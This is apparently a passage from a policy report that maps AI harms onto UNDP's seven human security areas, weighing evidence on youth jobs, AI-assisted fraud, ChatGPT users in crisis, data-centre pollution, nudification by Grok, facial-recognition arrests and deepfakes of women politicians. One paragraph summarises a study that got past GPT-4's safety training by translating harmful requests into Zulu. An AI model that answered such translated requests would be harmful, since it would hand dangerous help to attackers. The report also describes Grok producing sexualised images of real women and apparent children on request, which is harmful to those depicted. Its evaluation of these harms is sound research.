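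One of the more useful results is that neither list treats hunger as a harm in its own right. None of MIT's 24 descriptions mentions it. Abercrombie and colleagues mention it only as a consequence, once when people lose their livelihoods and once, as malnutrition, under damage to public health. Someone using MIT's list might therefore assess software used to decide who receives food rations without asking whether anyone will go hungry. UNDP's list makes that question hard to miss. Most AI systems will have no noticeable effect on food, and recording that will take a minute.

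### What fits badly

Seven of the nine subdomains without an area describe causes or faults: security weaknesses, competition between developers, weak governance, misaligned goals, unreliability, opacity and failures among interacting AI systems. These are not gaps in the seven areas, because the harm they do depends on where the AI is used. An opaque model might make people less secure if it is used in a hospital, but not if it sits on a computer that nobody uses.

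But an assessor with only the seven areas would know what to protect and very little about what might go wrong, which is a serious weakness for some of the largest risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, puts competitive dynamics among the five risks with the most severe expected harms, and the table has no area for it. The same experts gave 18 of the 24 subdomains at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Assessors also need a list of causes and faults, and can then use the seven areas to trace how each would harm people. MIT's two taxonomies follow a similar logic, since Slattery and colleagues meant one to capture the origins of risks and the other their effects.

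AI welfare also falls outside the seven areas, because UNDP's list is about the security of people. If AI systems could suffer, that would still matter morally. Only 3% of the documents in MIT's repository include the subject.

Privacy is a gap in the seven areas. Suppose a clinic's chatbot reveals a patient's diagnosis to her neighbours. She keeps her job, nobody threatens her, and her treatment continues. The seven areas would cover a thief who used the leaked data, or a government that used it against her, but not the exposure itself. AIAAIC's taxonomy covers it under human rights and civil liberties. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) goes further, with separate entries for medical, social and financial privacy.

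The seven areas cover much of the harm from false information. If a chatbot tells someone the wrong dose of a medicine, the harm is to their health, which the table already counts. Large amounts of false information can also leave people without shared facts to argue from, which affects community and political security. The remaining harm is believing something untrue when nothing else follows from it. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong date for a battle, for example, the loss is tiny. People may reasonably care about false beliefs like this, but they are a weak basis for a separate area of security.

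Loss of autonomy is the most serious omission. In a care home where software decides when each resident gets up, eats, goes out and sees visitors, the residents could be well fed, healthy and safe, with weekly family visits and pensions that arrive on time. They would do well in all seven areas even though they no longer ran their own lives. This is odd because human security should let people exercise their choices safely and freely. The Commission on Human Security's idea of empowerment comes close to covering autonomy, but none of the seven areas is devoted to control over one's own life.

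AI lists also differ on whether to include autonomy. Abercrombie and colleagues compared nine taxonomies, including their own, and found it in only four. Anthropic makes it one of five dimensions. Bengio and colleagues give it a chapter, citing early evidence that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and make people accept a system's output without checking it. This evidence concerns how people think and has little bearing on software that takes decisions away from them altogether, as in the care home.

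The seven areas partly cover emotional dependence. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, and that a small share of them show signs of greater loneliness and less social contact. Loneliness can fall under health, if health includes mental health, and the loss of friends can fall under community. The difficult case is a man who talks to a chatbot for hours every evening, would be distressed to lose it, and says he has never been happier. CSET's annotators, who could not agree about a football camera, would probably find his case harder, because it isn't obvious that he has lost anything.

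### Stretch an area or add an eighth?

Adding an eighth area for AI, or for digital technology in general, would be a mistake, because an area has to be something people can lose, and these are causes of loss. Both neighbours who could not pay their rent would be listed under "digital", separately from a third who lost the same amount to a pickpocket. The list would no longer group the same losses together whatever their cause, which is its main advantage.

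Khan and Prithula offer a useful test for this comparison. Their taxonomy contains 66 harms in eleven categories. For each category, they asked whether removing it would leave a harm that the remaining categories could not express without losing its moral meaning. All eleven categories passed, which is not very surprising because Khan and Prithula were assessing their own taxonomy.

Food security may fail this test, because much of what is bad about hunger can be described as lack of money and damage to health. It still belongs on the list as a reminder to ask about food. Privacy passes, and autonomy passes easily because no combination of the seven areas describes what the care home residents have lost.

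Widening an area works well when its purpose stays the same. Health can include mental health, which would cover most of the harm from emotional dependence, and personal security can include image-based sexual abuse. Adding privacy and autonomy to political security would make that area too broad, even though both are tied to basic rights. It would have to cover a care home's scheduling software along with torture and political detention. It would also move towards covering all human rights, the danger that Gasper and Gómez pointed out.

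The harms that fit none of the seven areas don't all belong together. AIAAIC's taxonomy puts loss of autonomy, loss of privacy, overreliance and the spread of false information under four different types of harm. An eighth area that held all of them would be a catch-all. An "information" area, which Britain's Ministry of Defence has added to its own list, could cover false information and privacy but would do little for the residents of the care home.

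Autonomy is the best candidate for an eighth area, and privacy could reasonably go with it as control over what others know about one's life. But governments and aid agencies already know the seven areas, and results become hard to compare if every user adds another. The MIT Incident Tracker is an example of extending a list moderately. It has ten categories based on CSET's and three additions: psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know and believe), and the sexual exploitation and abuse of children.

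CSET's framework also has an "other" category for harms that its users did not foresee. A similar category would suit the seven areas. An assessor could keep the areas as they are, read health broadly, and add a category for other losses, such as autonomy and privacy. If assessments repeatedly record the same loss there, that would make a much better case for an eighth area than a table of definitions can.

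## What AI harms appear under economic, food, health and environmental security?

Classifying an AI harm under an area of security does not establish that anyone has suffered it. Researchers, police and companies have now published large figures on jobs, fraud and mental health. Most of these figures are better evidence of who is in trouble than of whether AI caused it.

### Fewer first jobs

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, to follow one set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by how much language models could affect their tasks, and measured how employment had changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

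The study found no widespread job loss. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11% since 2022 in the two most exposed fifths, while growing by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is now about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

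Employment of young people in AI-exposed jobs has fallen mostly because employers hired fewer of them. Since 2022, young people in these jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them, as have young people elsewhere. The typical person affected is therefore a graduate who gets no offer, and she cannot point to an employer who dismissed her or a system that replaced her. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where they mostly use it to help them work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced staff.

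Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and say they do not estimate AI's causal effect. The table shows the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, and how it changes after adjusting for other features of the occupations. It uses a slightly different set of firms, which the researchers could follow back to 2018.

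| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and the last two figures are not statistically significant at the usual level. Something other than AI may have led employers to hire fewer graduates, or AI itself may have done so, because language models are good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. The payroll data cannot separate these explanations. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which over-represents large firms, than in national surveys.

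Much of the dispute is about when the deterioration began. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly unemployment insurance claims to show that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations started rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off afterwards. The risk started rising at around the same time as US interest rates. Once the researchers allowed for exposed occupations responding more strongly to interest rates, ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. Iscenko and Millet (2026) also reject AI as the explanation, in reply to an earlier version of the payroll study that reported a 16% decline.

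This is a good reason not to blame ChatGPT for everything that happened after November 2022. But insurance claims cover people who have lost a job, and most of the gap in the payroll data comes from people who never got one. Frank and colleagues recognised this and also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gap again opened before ChatGPT. However, those job records end in December 2024, and the payroll gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Interest rates could have caused the early slump, and AI could have partly caused the later one.

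Government records show a similar pattern to the payroll data. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses linked data on employers and their workers, grouped by industry and state. In the fifth of these groups most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Hiring dropped immediately. Changes in monetary policy might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in employment. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that total employment had changed no differently at firms that used AI intensively than at other firms.

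Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national survey to compare unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers. They found no significant rise, even when they counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking. There was also no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees.

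This contradicts the payroll study less than it seems to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop does not count as unemployed. In the ADP sample, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss. The evidence supports the fairly modest conclusion that young Americans find fewer openings in the occupations most exposed to AI, and that AI probably explains part of the shortfall, though nobody has shown how much.

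AI also helps some of the same people. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes a large field study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of novice customer-support workers much more than that of experienced ones. Frank and colleagues report that, after ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of the skills language models affect found their first job faster. But the gains and losses often go to different people. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which writers on one freelance platform were earning 5.2% less a month four months after ChatGPT's release, and other research in which demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%. Because both groups are freelancers, payroll records of full-time staff would not include them.

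Catastrophe thresholds count deaths, injuries and damaged property, so missing job offers would never reach one, however many there were. An assessment of economic security would include this loss and consider whether a public safety net would support the graduate. A worker who loses a job after ten years can usually claim unemployment insurance, but a graduate who has never had a job may not qualify, so the group with the clearest evidence of harm may also have the least protection from it.

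### Forty thousand dollars at a time

The official figures on AI-assisted fraud are simpler but less complete. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted complaints that mentioned AI separately for the first time in its report for 2025. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* lists 22,364 such complaints out of 1,008,597 (about 2%), with losses of $893 million out of $20.877 billion (about 4%).

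The average loss in a complaint that mentioned AI was therefore about $40,000, roughly twice the average for the others. The difference may mostly reflect the kind of fraud for which criminals use AI, rather than AI making fraud more costly. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI losses came from investment scams, which are expensive with or without AI. The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, lists these scams as the costliest type of internet crime in 2025, at $8.6 billion.

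The FBI says its AI figures may be too low. Many fraud victims never file a complaint, and someone who sent money to a voice she took for her son's might never learn that software had produced it. But some of these criminals would have stolen the same money with an ordinary phone call. The $893 million is the total reported losses in complaints that mentioned AI, and it could be well above or below the additional losses AI caused.

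Even combined, these losses are below California's threshold for a catastrophe, and far below OpenAI's. But $40,000 can be most of a retired person's savings, with no working years left to replace it. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to internet crime of all kinds in 2025, more than any other age group, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. An assessor of economic security would want to know what share of their savings the victims lost, but the published totals do not include it.

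### People in crisis who talk to a chatbot

The largest numbers under health security come from OpenAI's own data. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It does not give the number of users, but the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts it at more than 800 million a week at the time. The percentages therefore represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

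OpenAI also found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people. The three figures shouldn't be added together because some people belong to more than one group.

These estimates are fragile, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the conversations are so rare. A detector that catches most of them will also raise some false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 users who had shown no signs of suicidal planning, false alarms would account for 400,000 people, a third of the 1.2 million. The detector may also miss people who hide their intentions.

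A more basic limit is that the figures describe the users, not ChatGPT's effect on them. Some people in any very large population are thinking about suicide, and some of them will tell a chatbot. OpenAI published no comparison with similar people who don't use chatbots, and no information about what happened to the users afterwards. The 1.2 million figure does measure how many people might depend on a good answer. If ChatGPT responded badly to one in a hundred of them, that would be 12,000 people a week.

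ChatGPT's answers improved in OpenAI's tests. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated check found that 91% of the updated model's answers met OpenAI's standards, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. Clinicians who compared 630 answers found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o, an older model. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time across these mental-health tests, so their ratings depend partly on who is judging. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so ordinary conversations should go wrong less often.

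A chatbot can also help, because it is available at three in the morning to someone who would be ashamed to ring a friend, and a good reply can lead that person to a crisis line. OpenAI has not published how many people this has helped, so the benefit, like the harm, has no reliable estimate.

The lawsuits concern particular people, but so far they mainly show what families believe and intend to prove. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) covers one case, in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) reports a man's claim that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him, which, if true, belongs under personal security.

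Character.AI, which lets people create their own chatbots, filed for protection from its creditors on 12 October 2026. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) both connect the filing with families' claims that teenagers had killed or harmed themselves after using the service, but the bankruptcy is not a verdict on those claims.

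The company mainly blamed its costs for the bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court document in which the company cites high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company had more than $50 million in debt, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it blamed the cost of development. The lawsuits probably contributed to its failure, but a company can run out of money over claims that nobody has proved. A bankruptcy court deals with debts and doesn't determine why a child died. The filing may delay an answer to that question, because bankruptcy normally puts other lawsuits against a company on hold.

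A catastrophe threshold would exclude the 1.2 million people even if every lawsuit succeeded, because most of them are alive and no one has shown that ChatGPT injured them. OpenAI found them because it examined its users' health. It has since promised to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models, so a company can monitor everyday harm on this scale if it chooses to.

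### A world total and a neighbourhood

Data centres are the main reason AI appears under environmental security. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. AI facilities account for around three-quarters of the increase. The projection is based on governments' stated policies, and shortages of grid connections and equipment could slow the growth. It is useful for planning power stations, but it does not cover local air quality.

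In south Memphis, Tennessee, the AI company xAI ran gas turbines to power a data centre near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 35 turbines on the site in the spring of 2025, when xAI had no air permit for any of them. The company said that temporary turbines did not need one. In July 2025 the county health department approved 15.

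The group put the turbines' combined capacity at about 420 megawatts. If they had run at full power all year, they would have produced 3.7 terawatt-hours, less than 1% of the electricity that data centres used worldwide in 2025, so they would barely affect a global assessment. But gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog, and people who live nearby breathe far more of these gases than people elsewhere.

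It is unclear how much harm the turbines did. The city had the air tested in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured. The Southern Environmental Law Center objected that the tests left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. A few days of readings could not settle the question, because the effects of dirty air on asthma and heart disease build up over years.

Unlike the other harms, this one would escape frontier frameworks mainly because companies test what their models can do, though its size also matters. A model could pass every test for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control while the turbines that powered its training polluted a neighbourhood. Under environmental security, an assessor would examine the data centre as well as the software. The assessor would also need separate entries for world electricity use and local air quality, because electricity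 use could level off while the air near one data centre got worse.

### Food, an almost empty area

The comparison with MIT's list put no AI risk under food security. UNDP's *Human Security in the Digital Context* (2025) applies the seven areas to digital technology, but its food example is a benefit that does not depend on AI: farmers can use open satellite data on soil moisture to make better decisions about their crops.

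AI systems that select aid recipients can harm economic security by leaving out people who should receive money. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's government sent cash to poor people through their mobile phones, and researchers trained a machine-learning model to find the poorest from patterns in phone use. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, tested how often such a model wrongly excluded people. It made 4–21% fewer of these errors than the geographic methods the government was considering, but 9–35% more than methods based on a full register of households, which Togo did not have, would have made.

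The model was probably an improvement for the poor as a group, but it still missed many of them. Whether an assessor calls that a benefit or a harm depends on the alternative that was available. In Togo in 2020, the fair comparison was with the geographic methods. A country that already has a good register would do worse by replacing it with phone data.

The cash also affected what people ate. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023), by the same researchers, reports a randomised trial of the programme in which the payments improved recipients' food security, as measured by surveys. A poor family that the model missed therefore probably ate less well than it would have with the money. This is an inference from two studies, neither of which followed the missed families to see whether they went hungry. Estimates based on phone data did not show the improvement found in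 the surveys, so an agency that relied only on such data could also miss changes in hunger.

An almost empty food entry can mean that AI seldom affects food, or that researchers have recorded the effects under another name, as they did in Togo, where the targeting study counted people who missed a payment. An assessor who leaves the entry blank should therefore note whether anyone checked for effects on food. The distinction between food and money matters most when someone later corrects a system's mistake. An agency can pay a family the three months of aid it wrongly withheld, but a small child may have been malnourished all that time.

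## What AI harms appear under personal, community and political security?

Many AI harms to personal, community and political security cannot be undone. An agency can repay aid that it wrongly withheld, for example, but nobody can recall a fake nude photograph once strangers have copied it. These harms are also harder to measure than lost wages, and the published figures often count images, web pages or arrests without showing how many people AI harmed.

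### Undressed by software

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress her. Many of the resulting images were public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

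The group extrapolated its estimate of three million images from a sample of 20,000. It counted images of people in swimwear and underwear as well as in sexual poses, and did not establish how many started as photographs of real people, so the estimate is not a count of victims. But if only one image in a hundred showed a real woman who had not consented, that would still be 30,000 images in less than two weeks.

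In January X limited the feature to paying users, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the EU's decision to ban such software to the outrage over Grok. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

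The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the ban, calls these images sexual violence and abuse. It forbids companies to offer AI systems meant to make them. It also forbids general-purpose systems that people can foreseeably and repeatedly use to make them, if the company has no adequate safeguards. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

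The ban does not cover all of this harm. It covers realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. It leaves out partly nude images that reveal no intimate parts, so many of Grok's bikini pictures would probably have been allowed, however humiliating they were. The AI Act also exempts people who use a system privately, so a boy who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph probably falls outside the ban, though he may be committing a crime under national law.

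Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Testers uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a nonexistent person. No site rejected the picture because of its content, eight started undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

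This was the ethical way to run the test, but it cannot prove that a site broke the law, because the law protects only real, identifiable people. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators may need photographs that people have donated for the purpose. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) quotes Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes: "A ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras." Her complaint is fair, but it is too soon to judge enforcement after one day. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of these tools, and one site, run under Estonian law, appears to have closed.

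Women are by far the most likely targets of deepfake pornography. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched for 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU and linked 138 women and nine men to such material. After adjusting for age, prominence and several other differences, women were 33 times as likely as men to be affected. Politicians in countries with deepfake laws were no less likely to be affected, which Shultz attributes to weak enforcement. Those laws mostly apply after someone has found an image and complained.

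Once personal security includes image-based abuse, an assessor can record AI-generated images alongside other abuse of the same women. UNDP cites studies in which between 16% and 58% of women had experienced online violence. The wide range probably reflects different definitions, and most of this abuse does not need AI.

### Wrong face, real cell

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters for a watch theft he did not commit. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry image of the thief to Williams's driving licence photograph. The police then showed that photograph in a line-up to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody.

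Errors like this are likely when police search a large database. Suppose a system wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, and the police compare a thief's image with ten million licence photographs. If the thief isn't in the database, the search will return ten innocent people on average. They will all look something like the thief, so a witness who sees one of their photographs may well confirm the false match.

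By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had identified at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match, most of them Black. In several cases officers had not checked an alibi or other basic evidence. The count is a minimum because defendants often don't learn that police used the software. Nobody can calculate an error rate from it without knowing how many searches American police run and how many of the resulting arrests were correct, and neither figure is known.

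A wrong match can lead to months in jail. Local media in Fargo, North Dakota, reported in March 2026 that Angela Lipps, of Tennessee, had spent more than five months in jail after software linked her to a bank fraud in Fargo. Her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She said that she lost her home and car because she could not pay her bills from jail. An assessor would put her detention under personal security and the loss of her home under economic security, because the two losses need separate remedies.

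Wrongful arrest fits imperfectly under personal security, because UNDP's list of threats in that area includes torture by the state but not loss of liberty. Political security includes detention, but as a form of repression, and the police who arrested Lipps were looking for a fraudster. Wrongful arrest therefore fits better under personal security, unless the police are using the software against critics of the government.

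The errors may also fall unequally on different groups. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used 189 algorithms to compare pairs of photographs. Many of the algorithms made false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. In the search of ten million photographs, an error rate ten times as high would return a hundred innocent people. This unequal risk also belongs under community security because the whole group runs it, including the many members whom no officer ever stops.

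### Can a group be harmed?

UNDP saw communities as a source of both protection and oppression, but did not make clear whether community security is meant to protect the group or its members. With AI, this question arises most clearly in cases involving language and hate material.

AI models work less well in languages with less training text, including some with tens of millions of speakers. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered about 91% of the questions on a translated general-knowledge test in Spanish but about 81% in Yoruba, a West African language, so it gave about twice as many wrong answers in Yoruba. If the same gap affects medical questions, a Yoruba speaker faces a greater risk to her health, and an assessor can count that risk person by person.

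Safety training can also fail in less common languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of them in Zulu but to fewer than 1% in English. Developers have had three years to fix this, so the results are weak evidence about current models. They are also weak evidence of harm to Zulu speakers, because a criminal anywhere can translate a request into Zulu and use the answer to attack people in another country. The danger for Zulu speakers is that a chatbot responds badly when they write to it in a crisis.

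Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. They propose an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. Without such tests, an assessor would have to guess how large the safety gap is in most of these languages.

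To test whether a group has lost something beyond its members' individual losses, we can imagine compensating each member. If every Yoruba speaker learned perfect English and used the English version of the chatbot, they would all get better medical answers. But they would have one less reason to use Yoruba at work or school, and over two or three generations the language could lose much of its role in public life. This loss is not simply the sum of the wrong answers, because nobody can keep a language alive alone.

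When a community loses its language, the people who suffer are still individuals, such as a grandchild who cannot follow her grandmother's stories. Community security can cover things people can only have together without treating the group as having interests of its own. So if a girl asks a chatbot in her own language how to avoid genital mutilation, a good answer counts as making her safer, even if the elders consider it an attack on their traditions.

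Hate material can harm a group without showing any real member of it. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group in Washington, collected 1,326 AI-generated posts against Muslims in India from 297 public accounts between May 2023 and May 2025. The posts drew about 27 million engagements, and sexualised pictures of Muslim women drew the most. If the woman in such a picture does not exist, no one can complain of being shown in it. Europe's nudification ban would not apply either, because it protects only identifiable people.

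Those engagements don't measure harm, since some came from critics and one enthusiastic user can account for many. The researchers also chose accounts likely to post such material, so the collection cannot show how common it is across India. It does show why an assessor should also consider people who aren't in the pictures. A Muslim woman who has never appeared in one may be more afraid to travel alone after her neighbours have shared them.

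Evidence that AI-generated hate material caused violence is much weaker. Segun and colleagues write that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, but the war ended in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. They cite an article about hate speech on Facebook and Telegram, but people can easily write hate speech without AI.

A better-documented Ethiopian case involves AI that ranks posts. In November 2021 gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, after Facebook posts had named and falsely accused him. His son is suing Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya, arguing that its algorithms helped spread such posts. A court has agreed to hear the case but has not decided whether he is right. If he is, the professor's death belongs under personal security, and the fear the posts caused among other Tigrayans belongs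 under community security.

### Watched at home, targeted from abroad

AI surveillance closely fits UNDP's concern with repression by people's own governments. According to Segun and colleagues, Ugandan police said facial recognition cameras had helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects. The report they cite, from November 2020, describes a crackdown after protests against the government. The police figure does not show how many suspects were protesters or how many had committed a crime.

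A more accurate facial recognition system would have spared Robert Williams in Detroit, but it would also help a repressive government find more of the people who had marched against it. An audit that measures only wrong matches could therefore approve a system because it reliably identifies dissidents. An assessor concerned with political security would examine the purpose of the search and whether a court can stop it. Improving AI performance in a minority language carries a similar risk, because it also helps the police read that minority's messages.

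Segun and colleagues report that activists in Bulawayo, Zimbabwe, worry about cameras there, but not that the government has used the cameras against anyone. Fear can still cause harm if it keeps people away from meetings. To measure that harm, a researcher would have to find people who stayed away and ask them why, which is difficult where they have reason to distrust strangers who ask questions.

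Migrants may have more to fear from surveillance by the country where they live than by their country of citizenship, so an assessor should look at whichever state has power over them. UNDP's figure of more than 281 million migrants who may be exposed to digital surveillance includes every migrant in the world, and nobody knows how many of them AI systems track.

US immigration officers use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face with government records. The technology news site 404 Media reported in January 2026 that the app had given two different wrong names for one woman in detention. A citizen whom the app misidentifies can often prove her identity in other ways, but a migrant without papers may find this much harder, so the same error rate can be more dangerous for her.

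Governments usually treat foreign influence campaigns as attacks on the state. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian campaign. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them.

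The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. The operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention, but an official who judged the threat by counting AI-written texts might still rate the comments above the articles. The Russian campaign had the clearest effect, though the official denials show only that governments noticed its claims, not how many voters believed them.

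An assessor concerned with people would ask what harm these campaigns did to individuals. Voters may have lost some of the reliable information they need to choose a government, which is a political loss even if the campaign was run from abroad. The locals who worked at the Russian front centre apparently did not know whom they were working for and could now lose their jobs and reputations. A government's response can also do harm. If it blocks websites that criticise it in the name of stopping foreign lies, the assessor should record that separately as domestic repression.

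AI can also be used in dishonest political campaigns that involve neither repression nor foreign interference. Before Ghana's presidential election in December 2024, a self-described youth organisation used ChatGPT to write comments on its own social media posts, and OpenAI banned its accounts. Fake supporters can mislead voters, but the campaign did not stop anyone from speaking or voting. Political security would become too broad a category if assessors treated every dishonest campaign as equal to political detention.

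### One photograph, three entries

In September 2026 a photograph on social media appeared to show Bianca Motley Broom, the mayor of College Park, Georgia, in a bar kissing a man who was not her husband. She said someone had doctored it with AI. Williams (2026), in *AI deepfake accusation in College Park part of national trend, experts say*, calls it an apparent deepfake and reports that people responded with vulgar posts about the mayor. Motley Broom said people were using "the same tired playbook against women in leadership".

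The photograph isn't a nude, so Europe's ban would not have covered it even if she had been a mayor in Europe. Rhone (2026), in *Nonsexual deepfake images should have real consequences under Georgia law*, argues that legislators should widen the law to include such images. An assessor with the seven areas does not have to wait for them. The entries could look like this:

| Area | Who may have lost something | Possible loss | Evidence |
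|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | The mayor | Freedom from sexual harassment | Vulgar posts about her |
| Community | Other women in local public life | Equal standing with men | Her own account of a pattern; research on other politicians |
| Political | Voters in College Park | Honest information about their mayor | No measure of how many believed the image |

The personal entry has the best evidence, but the abuse fits UNDP's original wording only if it included threats or stalking. Damage to the mayor's reputation fits none of the seven areas and would go under "other". If the photograph turned out to be genuine, the abuse would still have happened but would not be an AI harm.

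Sexual deepfakes of women politicians belong under community security only if they also discourage women who are not in them. Martínez Collado (2026), in *La pornografía 'deepfake' contra las mujeres políticas se extiende por Europa*, quotes the view that these images are a way of disciplining all women. This is plausible, but the available numbers mostly concern the women targeted. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) cites research by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, in which 22% of the women in politics who had experienced digital violence had considered leaving political work altogether. To test the wider claim, researchers would have to survey women who had thought about standing for office and decided against it.

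For the political entry, the assessor would need to know how many voters saw the photograph and believed it. *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates* (Lepper, 2026) reports a survey in which 30% of voters said they had seen AI-generated or deepfake content about a candidate or politician before Britain's local elections in May. That figure includes voters who may have seen only jokes or clearly labelled images, and it does not measure how many believed what they saw. The entry is also not closely related to UNDP's concern with repression, unless someone in the mayor's own government was responsible for the photograph.

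Three entries do not make three incidents. Shultz and colleagues provide a real example of how easily the numbers can grow. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and sorted the results into five types:

| Type of result | Members |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual image online | 8 |
| Page that links the member's details to a nudifier app | 22 |
| Other page or request about the member still online | 11 |
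| Search result whose content can no longer be found | 37 |
| Search result from a website that authorities have closed | 26 |

The rows add up to 104, but the researchers found only 50 different members, because many appear in more than one row. Forty-six of the 50 are women, which gives the study's headline figure of one in six women members. Only eight members, all women, had a manipulated image online, or about one in 35 women members. A page that links a woman's portrait to a nudifier app is a hazard because anyone can use it to make an image, but the page does not prove that anyone has made one.

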